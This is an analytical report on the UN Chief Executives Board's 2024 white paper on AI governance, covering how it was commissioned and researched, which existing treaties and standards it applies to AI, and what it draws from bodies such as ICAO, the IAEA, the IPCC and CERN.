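# The UN System White Paper on AI Governance (2024)

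## How the white paper was commissioned, researched and approved

The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) is a 57-page study of how the UN's existing laws, standards and institutions could help govern artificial intelligence (AI). Governance here covers the rules that governments and others set for developing and using AI, and the bodies that write those rules and check compliance. A working group of UN officials prepared the study between October 2023 and April 2024. Interest in AI governance had grown quickly since late 2022 with the spread of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). Experts disagreed about whether to create a new international body to govern AI or rely on existing institutions.

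The working group mostly favored existing institutions and did not propose a new AI agency. It recommended that global AI governance be based on international law, including the UN Charter and human rights law, and that it build on initiatives already under way in the UN. It also concluded that no single institutional model suits every use of AI. Many agencies would continue to handle research, standard-setting, monitoring and training, in what the group called a "decentralized network of networks".

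### Who coordinates the UN system

The UN system consists of the UN itself, its funds and programmes, and specialized agencies that are legally separate from it. These agencies include the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications networks, and the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO). Each has its own mandate and governing body, and the Secretary-General cannot simply order a specialized agency to adopt a policy. UN organizations therefore have to coordinate to reach a common position on AI. The Secretary-General chairs the highest-level forum for this, the Chief Executives Board (CEB), whose 31 members all head UN organizations.

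Two committees support the CEB. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) coordinates policy, and the High-level Committee on Management (HLCM) deals with internal matters, including rules for the UN's own use of AI. HLCP set up the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI in October 2020 and chose the ITU and UNESCO to lead it jointly, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*. Before the white paper, the group drafted ten ethical principles for the use of AI by UN entities (the system's individual organizations and departments). The CEB endorsed the principles in September 2022. More than 40 entities belonged to the group when it wrote the white paper.

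The officials at every level of this structure do not represent governments. States make international law by negotiating treaties and by voting in the General Assembly and the agencies' own conferences, so CEB endorsement creates no duty for any state. Some of the treaties the working group discussed bind the countries that have ratified them, but they did so before the white paper existed. The working group phrased even its recommendations to the agencies as matters "for consideration".

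### From the request to the official text

The request came from a joint session of the two committees in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme and chair of HLCP, and Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management and chair of HLCM, presided, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023). The committees agreed that HLCM would work on a framework for the UN's own use of AI, while the working group, under HLCP, would analyse the institutional models and international rules within the UN system that could apply to global AI governance. The working group had until the end of the year to produce a first draft and until March to produce a full one.

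Three weeks later, on 26 October, Secretary-General António Guterres launched a separate effort, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), made up of outside experts and co-chaired by Carme Artigas and James Manyika. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of deliberations* (2023) records that he expected it to make recommendations on the opportunities of AI, on a shared understanding of its risks, and on international governance, including options for new institutions. He hoped its advice would feed into the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states were due to adopt in September 2024. The white paper became the agencies' joint submission to the Advisory Body, describing what they already had in place.

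The CEB discussed AI governance at its session of 9 and 10 November 2023, where members saw early results from the working group's survey. Members thought that self-regulation by the technology industry would not be enough, because voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. They also thought that new binding treaties would be politically difficult to negotiate and slow to amend when the technology changed. Non-binding texts were easier to produce, but companies might ignore them. These drawbacks help explain why an inventory of existing rules appealed to members. The following March, HLCP members argued in roughly these terms for looking first at the rules already in force.

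In December the working group's preliminary findings went to the Advisory Body's co-chairs through the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. That same month the Advisory Body published its interim report, "Governing AI for Humanity", which the working group then used as a source. HLCP members later said the draft white paper was well aligned with the interim report. Both groups favoured anchoring AI governance in the UN Charter and human rights law, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be, because each group had seen the other's early work.

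HLCP considered the full draft in New York on 11 and 12 March 2024. Tomas Lamanauskas, Deputy Secretary-General of the ITU, and Gabriela Ramos, an Assistant Director-General of UNESCO, presented it by video link. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024) records strong support and very little dissent. Members added to the draft's list of risks, naming effects on peace, financial stability, decent work, international shipping and gender equality. Lamanauskas acknowledged gaps in existing governance, for example in international security. Philip Thigo, a member of the Advisory Body, joined an earlier part of the meeting. Andersen stressed that the committee's process was distinct from the Advisory Body's.

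The committee approved the draft on condition that the working group add members' final comments, and asked its secretariat to send the finished paper to the Advisory Body. Final approval followed on 16 April, after a consultation across the UN system. The advance version of the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) bears that date.

The CEB then "welcomed" the outcome, according to a note to the summary in the official text, or "endorsed" it, according to the introduction. The session records suggest that these were two separate events. In November 2023 the CEB welcomed the outcomes of the Copenhagen session, which included the decision to commission the paper. The April 2024 version, which predates the CEB's next session, has "welcomed" in both places, so the word almost certainly referred to that decision.

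Members of the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) endorsed the finished white paper electronically, along with three other documents, according to the board's *Summary of deliberations* (2024). They did so outside the board's session in Santiago on 2 and 3 May 2024, which covered AI governance as part of a discussion of the coming Summit of the Future. The summary gives no date for the endorsement, but it must have happened by 24 July, the date on the summary itself. The UN published the official text of the white paper on 9 August as an addendum to the Santiago summary, and reissued it for technical reasons on 24 October.

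### How the working group did its research

The working group organized its research around three focus areas:

- The first is existing instruments, meaning any text that sets or supports rules, from a treaty to a technical standard or a toolkit. The group counted more than 50 that apply to AI or to neighbouring fields such as data and copyright.
- The second is the functions that UN institutions perform, such as scientific assessment, standard-setting and monitoring, and how these might carry over to AI.
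- The third is lessons from the way UN bodies take decisions, including how they speed up in an emergency and how they prepare for technologies that are still emerging.

Desk research began in early October 2023. It covered recent proposals for international AI institutions, with particular attention to the debate over whether the world needs a new one. The official text cites four such works, two of them from the UN's own university. At the same time the working group sent a survey to 57 UN entities and received 45 replies, a response rate of 79 per cent. (The advance version put the number of replies at 44, although its own list of respondents had 45 names.)

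That is a good response rate, but some of the absences matter. The working group named the entities that replied but not the 12 that did not. The International Maritime Organization is missing from the list of respondents, even though the working group treated the governance of shipping as one of the models with lessons for AI. The World Meteorological Organization and UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for cities, are also missing. Yet four UN-Habitat texts appear in the annex of instruments, which the working group described as the product of the survey. At least part of the annex must have come from another source, perhaps the consultation before final approval.

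The working group then interviewed ten of the entities that had replied. Each interview took place by video and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The format was semi-structured: interviewees received a set of questions beforehand, and the conversation could move beyond them. The group chose the ten for the relevance and depth of their survey replies, looking for entities that met criteria of four kinds:

- they had instruments specifically on AI;
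- they had instruments in related fields, or ones that could extend to AI;
- they had experience with complex global problems, such as involving companies in governance or coordinating standards across a sector;
- they had work under way or planned on the main risks that the survey had identified.

These are sensible criteria for collecting examples, but they bias the sample towards agencies with work to report. The interviews were meant to explore points that the survey replies had left open, yet they went to the entities that had given the fullest replies. This procedure was unlikely to find an agency that had tried to write AI rules and given up, though interviewing one would have been informative.

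### What the survey found, and how far it reaches

Of the 45 entities that replied, 37 (82 per cent) were using AI or exploring possible uses of it. The working group put this under the heading that AI "is already widely used" in the UN system. The figure does not quite support that, because it combines entities already using AI with those only considering it, and the group did not report the two separately.

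Of those 37 entities, 28 (76 per cent) had written internal guidelines on the use of AI, and the other nine were using or exploring AI without any. If none of the eight remaining respondents had guidelines, about 62 per cent of all respondents had them. All these figures come from an early analysis that the CEB saw on 9 November 2023, about five weeks after the research began, so they describe the UN in autumn 2023 and are of little use for judging its use of AI since.

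The survey also asked which AI risks the UN system should prioritize. A majority of respondents put data bias, discrimination and a deepening digital divide (the gap between those with and without access to digital technology) among their top three. Misinformation and disinformation made with AI ranked next, followed by rapid deployment without adequate safeguards, then cybersecurity. The working group published the order without the vote counts, so the margins are unknown. Respondents were choosing risks for the UN to work on, not necessarily the ones they considered gravest. A development agency could reasonably pick the digital divide because it has programmes to reduce it, while believing that another danger is worse.

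The entities agreed most on what the UN system should do. Virtually all of them named building the capacity of public administrations, meaning governments' ability to regulate AI and use it well, as the top priority. Support for AI literacy and for digital public infrastructure came next. The need is real. Guterres had told the CEB in November that governments were weak in AI expertise compared with the private sector. But many of these entities already train officials and advise ministries, so their near-unanimity is only modest evidence of how useful that work is.

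The research as a whole calls for the same caution, because agencies described their own instruments and experience and no outsider tested their answers. This hardly matters for some purposes, such as compiling an inventory. The ITU knows which AI standards it has published, and a list of such texts is useful to a government that has never seen them in one place. The working group also stated that it did not intend to assess the quality of the instruments or compare them with those of other organizations.

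The larger conclusion is harder to support. In its recommendations, the working group wrote that the functions AI governance needs "have already been tested by the entities surveyed", but its evidence came largely from those entities. Neither the consultation before 16 April nor the later approvals added an outside check, because the working group, HLCP, the CEB and those consulted all came from the UN system. Agencies also have an interest in the finding that AI governance should build on existing agencies. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and they may well know the most about the question. But the working group would have needed other evidence to show that existing institutions would do better than a new one. Such evidence could have come from governments that had tried to apply these instruments to AI, or from the companies whose behaviour the instruments are supposed to change, but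 the survey went to neither group.

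## Which existing laws, standards and guidelines the paper applies to AI

The working group drew on the survey to compile an inventory of instruments, which appears as a table in annex IV of the UN Chief Executives Board's white paper. The table has three groups. The first covers AI itself, and the second covers neighbouring subjects such as data, copyright and online information. The third contains general laws and policies that could apply to AI, many of them written long before AI became important. The working group chose these groups for ease of analysis, not as a legal classification, and the boundaries are loose in places. For example, the main text discusses copyright treaties among the general laws, while the table lists them under neighbouring subjects.

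### What the inventory contains

The working group counted "over 50" instruments, but annex IV has 72 rows. Neither number is very informative, because the ITU's more than 100 technical standards share a single row, while other rows list documents that set no rules, such as a regional AI index and a report on digital trade. The table also omits texts that the working group relied on elsewhere, including the UN Charter. The breakdown by group is more informative.

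| Group in annex IV | Rows | Marked binding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| On AI | 19 | 0 | UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI; WHO guidance on AI for health; UNICEF guidance on AI for children |
| Interrelated with AI | 23 | 5 | Berne Convention (copyright); the Universal Postal Union's data-sharing agreement; UNICEF's policy on personal data |
| Applicable to AI | 30 | 20 | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights; ILO convention on discrimination at work; Chicago Convention (civil aviation) |

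(One report on terrorism could belong to either of the first two groups, which would move the count by one.)

Two of the 25 ticks in the binding column are doubtful. According to the table's note, a tick means that the instrument binds the states that have ratified it. The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction has a tick, which looks like a mistake, because governments adopted it in 2015 as a voluntary agreement that states do not ratify. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework also has one, but it is a lending policy that applies to borrowers through the projects the bank finances and creates no duties for states in general.

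Without those two, the third group has 18 binding instruments. Nine are the UN's core human rights treaties and six are conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The other three cover civil aviation, biological weapons and states' duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The most recent of the 18 date from 2006.

The binding law in the inventory is general. All 19 texts written specifically for AI are voluntary, so a government could ignore them without breaking a treaty. Governments do have duties under the general treaties they have joined, but they must work out for themselves how those duties apply to AI, such as what a right to privacy requires of a company that trains a language model.

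### The texts written for AI

The broadest of these is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, about a year before generative AI began to spread. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from research and design through use to disassembly. It first sets out values such as human dignity and fairness, then policies for particular areas, including health, employment, education and the environment.

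Even the specific advice is softly worded. In one provision, states "should encourage private sector companies" to give scientists access to their data, especially in poorer countries. This is voluntary for both the states and the companies.

UNESCO's main tool for putting the Recommendation into practice is the readiness assessment methodology, a structured review of how well prepared a country is for AI. The government sets up a steering committee of ministers and representatives of business, universities and civil society. The review then looks for gaps in five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. UNESCO publishes the report online, and countries discuss the findings at its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI so they can learn from each other.

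Some findings concern law, such as the recommendation in Chile's assessment that the country update its data protection and cybersecurity laws. Many others concern a country's ability to use AI, and UNESCO (2025) summarized several of these for a UN commission on science and technology. In Senegal, agricultural tools trained on data from French-speaking urban areas worked poorly in the countryside. In South Africa, 15 per cent of people had basic computer skills, compared with a global average of about 44 per cent. Kenya's assessment found internet connectivity of 17 per cent in rural areas and 44 per cent in urban areas. Such findings are useful to a ministry planning investment, but they have little to do with controlling what AI developers do.

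UNESCO's AI readiness assessment has spread since the white paper came out. In 2024 the working group described pilots in a first cohort of 50 countries. By November 2025 UNESCO put the number at over 70, including countries where the assessment was still under way. India published its report at the AI Impact Summit in 2026 after consulting more than 600 people from government, industry, universities and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. Kazakhstan has also begun an assessment, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*.

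The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has expanded a similar assessment more slowly than planned. When the working group wrote the White Paper, UNDP had carried out the assessment in three countries and intended to extend it to 35 during 2024. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 "AI Landscape Assessments" completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. These appear to be the same exercise under a new name.

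These counts measure how many governments have taken part, not how many changed a law or refused to buy a harmful system as a result. UNESCO seems to regard that work as unfinished. 杨 (2026) reported in *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* that the September 2026 forum was to explore how to turn ethical principles into practice, almost five years after states adopted the Recommendation. Asa Regner, UNESCO's deputy director-general, told the opening session that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI.

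The evidence of uptake is better for some narrower texts. Scotland built UNICEF's guidance on AI for children into its national AI strategy. INTERPOL and 15 law enforcement agencies tested a toolkit on responsible AI from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI. UNICRI also helped draft a framework on facial recognition in police investigations, which some states were considering writing into national law. A voluntary text can become binding this way, but only in countries whose legislatures adopt it.

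### How general law reaches AI

The Berne Convention, which protects authors' works, is clearly relevant to language models because developers train them on large amounts of copyrighted text, but it does not settle whether this use is allowed. The working group recorded the practice only as a concern and noted growing disagreement over what counts as fair use of data. In patent law, it is uncertain whether an inventor can patent something developed jointly with an AI system, or how to meet the duty to disclose how an invention works when part of it is a model that nobody can fully explain.

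The UN System White Paper on AI Governance relies more on human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, free expression and fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers fields such as health, employment and social security, where governments increasingly use automated systems. States must respect these rights themselves and protect people from violations by others. The duty to protect matters most for AI because companies build most of the systems.

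In a footnote, the white paper gives the example of a protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The protocol deals with the sale and sexual exploitation of children and binds the states that have ratified it. In 2019, the committee of experts that monitors the convention adopted guidelines on implementing the protocol. The guidelines don't mention AI, but they encourage states to include "representations of non-existing children" in their laws on child sexual abuse material. That wording covers such images however they are made, so the guidelines apply to AI-generated ones without an amendment to the treaty.

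The reasoning is sound, and it shows that a well-drafted rule can cover technology that didn't exist when it was written. The working group gave the example of deepfakes, which usually depict a real person. The phrase matters more for images of wholly invented children, where a defendant could otherwise argue that the image shows no child.

The protocol affects an offender, though, only if the state ratifies it, the legislature writes an offence that covers invented children, and the police enforce that law. The guidelines interpret the protocol but are not a treaty, and on this point they only encourage states to act. In a country that ratified the protocol and did nothing more, a person who generated such images might have committed no crime.

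Other treaties work similarly. The working group suggested that a biased automated hiring system could fall under the convention on discrimination against women. The committee that monitors the convention on racial discrimination addressed AI directly in its 2020 recommendation on racial profiling by the police.

### Whether human rights law binds AI companies

Human rights treaties bind states. The working group used a weaker term for companies, writing that businesses "have a responsibility to respect human rights". The phrase comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which are not a treaty. No UN committee can order an AI developer to withdraw a model, but a state can if its laws allow it.

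The working group pointed out that most of the companies that build AI models and supply their hardware are in a handful of countries. Many of the people affected live elsewhere. The government of a small country may have a duty to protect its citizens from a foreign company's product but have little power over the company. The company's home state has that power, but lawyers disagree about how far that state's human rights duties extend to people abroad.

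The working group cited Kate Jones's 2023 study for the London institute Chatham House as one of the calls to use human rights law as a binding framework for AI. Human rights law is binding in the sense that governments must answer for what they permit. For an AI company, the practical question is nearly always what national law requires.

### Technical standards and their limits

The ITU's standards deal more directly with engineering. A technical standard is an agreed specification, for example of how a product should perform or how to test it. By 2024 the ITU had published over 100 standards on AI and had another 120 in development. It often works with agencies that specialize in the field: the WHO on health, the Food and Agriculture Organization on farming, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe on automated driving.

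A standard can require a system to be robust to errors, fail safely or produce explainable outputs, which no human rights treaty does. It can also set out how developers should carry out research and deployment. But the examples in annex IV are mostly more modest. They concern AI in telecommunications, network management and smart cities, where standards are usually meant to make equipment work together. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many ITU standards would make a powerful AI system safer.

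Companies adopt these standards voluntarily unless a treaty or national law requires them to, or a government buys only compliant products. Market pressure also works, as when a hospital insists that the diagnostic software it buys meet a standard. But the working group doubted that this pressure would be enough for fundamental research and other activities far from any sale. A laboratory's internal experiments, for example, have no customer who could insist on a standard. The working group suggested that a monitoring mechanism might be needed to check whether anyone was applying the standards.

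The working group also worried about who writes the standards. Good standards on human rights questions need input from civil society, poorer countries and the people a system may affect, and the working group admitted that including them was difficult. The ITU's more flexible working groups are open to everyone on an equal footing, which removes a formal barrier, but following months of technical negotiation still takes money and expertise. The working group therefore proposed teaching civil society about the technology and engineers about human rights.

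### Where people can complain

The working group found no internationally coordinated way for people harmed by AI to seek redress. Voluntary projects record AI incidents but don't provide compensation. The group pointed to existing UN procedures as possible models, and suggested that the human rights bodies could take on more AI cases if they had more capacity.

A woman rejected by a biased hiring system would first go to her own country's courts. If they failed her, and her state had accepted the procedure, she could complain to the committee on discrimination against women that the state had failed to protect her. The complaint would be against the state, not the employer or the company that sold the software. The working group also considered an international or regional committee to receive complaints about AI. It saw this as an addition to national courts, mainly for people who had already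 exhausted them.

Another model is the ILO, where independent experts regularly examine how states apply the conventions they have ratified, and a committee of governments, employers and workers discusses the findings. Separate procedures handle complaints, including a special one for violations of freedom of association. A trade union could in principle use this system against a government that let employers screen workers with discriminatory software. Several of the group's other examples are less relevant. UNESCO's convention on cultural diversity, for instance, has states report every four years on what they have done, which gives an injured person no way to bring a complaint.

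The human rights bodies were struggling before AI added to their work. In *AI Global Governance*, a draft report for two civil society organizations, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) used mainly public documents and a few interviews to assess 17 institutions that others had proposed as models for governing AI. They praised two of the main treaty committees as open and predictable, but also found a backlog of individual complaints, too little money and insufficient compliance by states. In the Universal Periodic Review, where governments examine each other's human rights records, a state can ignore the recommendations. Sending AI complaints to the same bodies without more staff would add to the backlog.

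Canales and colleagues also examined a procedure for complaints against companies, which the working group left out of its list of models. Governments that follow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's guidelines for multinational enterprises run national contact points, which hear these complaints out of court and have handled more than 500 cases since 2000. The procedure brings companies into talks with the people who complain about them, but it is slow and its quality varies by country. Canales and colleagues wanted something stronger than voluntary enforcement.

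### Whether existing law is enough

According to the UN Chief Executives Board's report of the session at which HLCP members discussed the draft, they favored relying on existing law because treaties are slow to make and because some existing law already applies to AI, including the conventions on children's rights and on discrimination against women.

Making new rules is slow, which is a good reason to use existing law now. It is a weaker reason not to start on new rules, since waiting would delay them further. The paper is right that existing law applies to AI, but this only establishes what the law covers. The working group said it had not assessed how good the instruments were, and its chapter on them cites no case in which a court or UN committee used one of the listed treaties to remedy a harm caused by AI.

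The working group's own list of risks is also hard to reconcile with the idea that existing law is sufficient. The group described hundreds of AI principles with too little accountability, and it acknowledged that enforcement depends on each government's legal capacity, resources and willingness to regulate. It also saw a case for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk AI, but nothing in annex IV provides them.

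The absence of some duties from existing law is a better argument for a new treaty than weak enforcement alone, because the same governments would have to carry out the new treaty and would face the same enforcement problem. Existing treaties already cover wrongs such as discrimination and the production of abuse images, so when people use AI to commit them, the remaining work is mostly at the national level. Those treaties provide much less guidance on how a developer should test a general-purpose model before releasing it, or what level of risk should stop the release.

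## What the paper learns from existing UN institutions

In 2023, many proposals for governing AI were modeled on existing international bodies. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023), written for the United Nations University, described several of them. Some proposals called for regular scientific assessments like those on climate change, and others for new commissions or a set of linked organizations. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues favored UN leadership because AI's risks cross borders and uncoordinated rules would leave gaps and overlaps.

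The working group cited this study but compared institutions one function at a time. It concluded that no single model suits every function and that several bodies should share the work. Two of its main models, the physics laboratory CERN and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, are not UN organizations, although UNESCO helped found CERN.

### Agreeing on the evidence

The model for scientific consensus is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments and periodically assesses climate research. A contact point in each country keeps a list of national experts who can contribute. The working group concluded that assessments by independent experts from many disciplines make a problem harder to dismiss and help governments agree on what to do. It worried that a few companies control much of the information about AI research and safety,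 and that announcements about milestones such as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could create market hype.

Canales and colleagues were more critical of the IPCC in their human rights assessment of possible models. Each assessment cycle lasts about five years, more than three times as long as the period between generative AI's first wide use and the white paper's approval. Most of the IPCC's experts come from richer countries, and governments adopt its reports by consensus, so they can keep out inconvenient evidence. Canales and colleagues therefore wanted an AI body to collect evidence widely and report disagreements among experts, without having to reach a consensus. This seems right for AI, where experts disagree about how serious some of the main risks are.

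Another problem, noted by Canales and colleagues, was that AI developers had no clear channels for sharing what they knew with governments. A panel that reviewed only published research would miss a lot, however good its experts were. The same applies to the scientific panel on AI that the UN has since created.

### Agreeing on rules

At the ILO, trade unions and employers' organizations help set standards on an equal footing with governments. Before the ILO adopts a standard, its staff do years of research, experts meet, and the staff write a report on existing law and practice. The three parties then hold two rounds of consultation. The working group concluded that everyone with a large stake in a standard should help write it.

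Representing the people affected is harder for AI, because workers and employers already have organizations that can negotiate for them, while people refused a loan by an algorithm generally do not. The working group's example of UNAIDS, the UN's HIV/AIDS programme, may be a closer match. Representatives of people living with HIV sit on its board, so some of those most affected take part directly in decisions.

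The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was the first treaty that every country ratified. It phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, and it has put the layer on course to recover. The working group attributed this success partly to scientific and political consensus and partly to the narrowness of the problem. Governments could agree on a specific task, such as replacing chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, and on a timetable. The working group saw the same advantage in the WHO's tobacco treaty, which calls for specific measures such as banning sales to minors.

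The white paper suggested dividing AI in a similar way, separating uses such as climate modelling and public health from commercial and military ones. Agreement on narrow topics could bring "small but material wins" sooner. That is plausible, but the Montreal Protocol succeeded by restricting a harmful product, and the working group's examples of narrow topics are mostly beneficial uses that few governments would oppose. Agreement on them would be weak evidence that states could agree to restrict something profitable. General-purpose models are also hard to divide by use, since the same model can help with climate research and a cyberattack.

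### How aviation standards gain force

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, cannot enforce its standards, yet states widely accept them. The process works as follows:

1. Technical bodies develop a proposed standard. It typically takes about two years to get from the initial proposal to adoption, according to ICAO, which manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.
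2. ICAO's Council, a permanent body that the member states elect, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. Companies can contribute advice but have no vote.
3. The standard goes to all member states and takes effect unless a majority of them register disapproval, as ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* explains.
4. Each state must then apply the standard or notify ICAO of how its own practice differs.
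5. ICAO audits how well each state supervises aviation and how far it complies with the standards.
6. Other countries can refuse entry to those that fall short.

The working group wrote that American authorities can keep a flight out of US airspace if it does not comply with ICAO standards. Its source, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), describes a broader power, under which the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight system falls short. China and the European Union have related policies.

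The difference matters for anyone copying the model because a well-run airline can lose access to a large market if its government supervises aviation badly. That gives the airline a reason to press for better supervision. States can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states, and ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from states that do not comply. The WHO inspects vaccine manufacturers and checks their products against international standards, but national regulators decide which vaccines to allow. In all three cases, the UN agency provides standards and information, while governments handle enforcement.

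The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a firmer legal basis. Its safeguards, the checks that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, rest on binding agreements between the agency and each state. The agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose penalties. Those penalties depend on the Council's members agreeing to act, whereas an aviation regulator can refuse entry to a foreign airline without asking any other government.

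### Why these models do not transfer directly

The working group gave two reasons for caution. First, countries spent decades agreeing on safety in aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, and they have no such agreement on AI. An aircraft cannot fly until it meets the safety criteria, whereas companies were releasing AI systems at a record rate while governments still disagreed about how safe they needed to be. Second, AI systems are diffuse, decentralized and sometimes open-source, in which case anyone can download and modify them. Some reduced versions of AI models run on an ordinary laptop, which makes them harder for an inspector to find than a ship.

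The point about decentralization is stronger for the use of AI than for its development. Relatively few companies could create the most advanced models, as Trager and colleagues pointed out, but many more people could run a copy. Regulators could therefore inspect developers before a release, somewhat as they inspect aircraft makers, but they would have much more trouble recalling a model afterward.

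Trager and colleagues proposed a new organization that would certify national jurisdictions, not companies or individual AI systems. It would set minimum standards and check whether each government had adopted and could enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialized chips to those countries.

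National regulators would license the development of models above a certain amount of computation, the companies that train them, and large data centers. The organization could monitor companies directly for small states that lacked the staff to do it. Countries with leading AI companies would inspect those companies themselves, which would reduce the risk of international inspectors learning technical secrets and passing them on.

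Certification could also require a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would need to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues supported linking the rules to trade with some evidence from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those enforced through trade or finance did better.

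This proposal is a more developed answer to the enforcement problem than anything in the white paper. The working group cited the study for its account of aviation but did not assess the proposal. It discussed certifying AI systems instead, with a different approach for each sector.

The proposal does not remove the working group's first obstacle, though, because it assumes that states can agree on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear weapons, and they were unsure whether the new organization should belong to the UN. Customs officers would also find it harder to stop software than an aircraft. If a large market left the system, others might follow.

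The proposal's three models are ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates countries' controls on money laundering and publicly lists those with weak ones. In their human rights assessment, Canales and colleagues advised against using the task force as a model for AI. They found that its rules had led banks to refuse services to customers and regions they considered risky, which harmed vulnerable people and civil society groups. Those affected had no way to seek redress. A ban on AI from uncertified countries could similarly hurt companies and users who had done nothing wrong, particularly in countries with weak regulators.

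Canales and colleagues also disagreed with the working group about the IAEA, which both promotes nuclear energy and guards against its misuse. They thought these tasks could conflict. The working group saw an advantage in combining them, because the promise of civilian benefits can persuade more countries to join. It recommended similar "dual action" on AI, covering safety and development. Both views have some merit, since poorer countries have less reason to join a body that only restricts them, but an agency that promotes a technology may be slow to criticize it.

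Canales and colleagues wanted the UN to begin with research, risk monitoring and coordination of standards, and to address access to the technology and accountability later, once there was more agreement. This fits the evidence from aviation, where audits work because there is an agreed standard to audit against.

### Paying for research and access

The white paper uses CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, as its model for sharing the cost of research. UNESCO's member states called for such a laboratory in 1950, and it opened four years later. When the working group studied it, CERN had 23 member states and cost more than 1 billion Swiss francs a year, more than one country or a handful could afford. The working group thought governments could pool money in the same way to build AI for public purposes such as health and climate research. It pointed out that industry produced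 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, while universities produced only three.

The white paper's figures for the cost of AI are badly out of date. Citing a news article from March 2023, the working group wrote that training a large language model with 65 to 170 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could cost $2.4 million to $4 million. That was too low for leading models even then. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The white paper's annex on risks mentions models with trillions of parameters.

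The low figure weakens the working group's argument. A single ministry or a wealthy university could afford $4 million, so there would be little need for a CERN for AI at that price. The case for sharing costs is much stronger at $100 million or more per model, especially since researchers need many experiments, not just one training run.

CERN publishes its research, and its founding convention rules out military work. This openness would be harder to copy with AI, because a powerful model has military and criminal uses whatever its makers intend. The working group recommended further discussion of open-source AI, which it thought could help people with few resources but was not a "silver bullet". It did not say which results a shared laboratory should keep private.

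The paper uses the Global Fund as its model for finance. Governments, foundations and civil society groups sit on the fund's board, and local partners design programmes for their own countries. The fund pays according to results, with extra money for demonstrated progress. Local design is probably a more useful lesson for AI than payment by results. A donor can count the patients a health programme treats, but it is less clear what it should count when funding a country's ability to use or regulate AI.

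### Dividing the work among agencies

Cybersecurity is the paper's main example of several UN bodies sharing one subject. The ITU helps countries set up computer emergency response teams and runs drills. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime handles cybercrime, and the Human Rights Council and the UN human rights office deal with effects on human rights. The Office for Disarmament Affairs covers governments' use of digital technology where it affects international security. General Assembly working groups have also discussed how states should behave online.

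The arrangement makes sense because these tasks require different expertise. A specialist in network security may not be the right person to judge a surveillance law. The working group described who does what, but gave no evidence that this division of labor had reduced attacks or prevented duplication.

A system that divides governance among agencies would have more difficulty with a general-purpose AI model than with most subjects. The WHO can advise on the model's use in hospitals and the ILO on its use in hiring, but neither is responsible for deciding whether the model is safe to release. Dividing the work this way succeeds only if someone has that responsibility too.

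### Speed

The working group distinguished three kinds of agility: rules that are easy to update, decision-making that can move quickly, and fast responses to emergencies. It found examples of each:

- The ITU has a fast-track procedure that can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks.
- Amendments to the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention can apply to a state unless it opts out, so the ILO does not have to wait for each state to ratify them.
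- The UN refugee agency issues interim guidance while it waits for standards that cover the whole UN system. It can also mobilize emergency funds quickly when a crisis begins.

These precedents are useful but limited. The ITU's five weeks cover only the approval of a standard, not drafting it or building support for it. Its standards are also mostly voluntary, which makes them easier to approve. The ILO's shortcut works because states have already ratified the convention, including its rules for amendments. AI has no comparable global treaty. A new one could include an opt-out procedure, but states would first have to negotiate and ratify the treaty in the ordinary way.

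The working group cautioned that agility in a small project differs from agility in a whole institution or in negotiations among all member states. It suggested that moving fast enough might require regional or sector-specific rules. The UN Chief Executives Board's white paper leaves open how agencies should speed up their procedures, but calls this an important next step.

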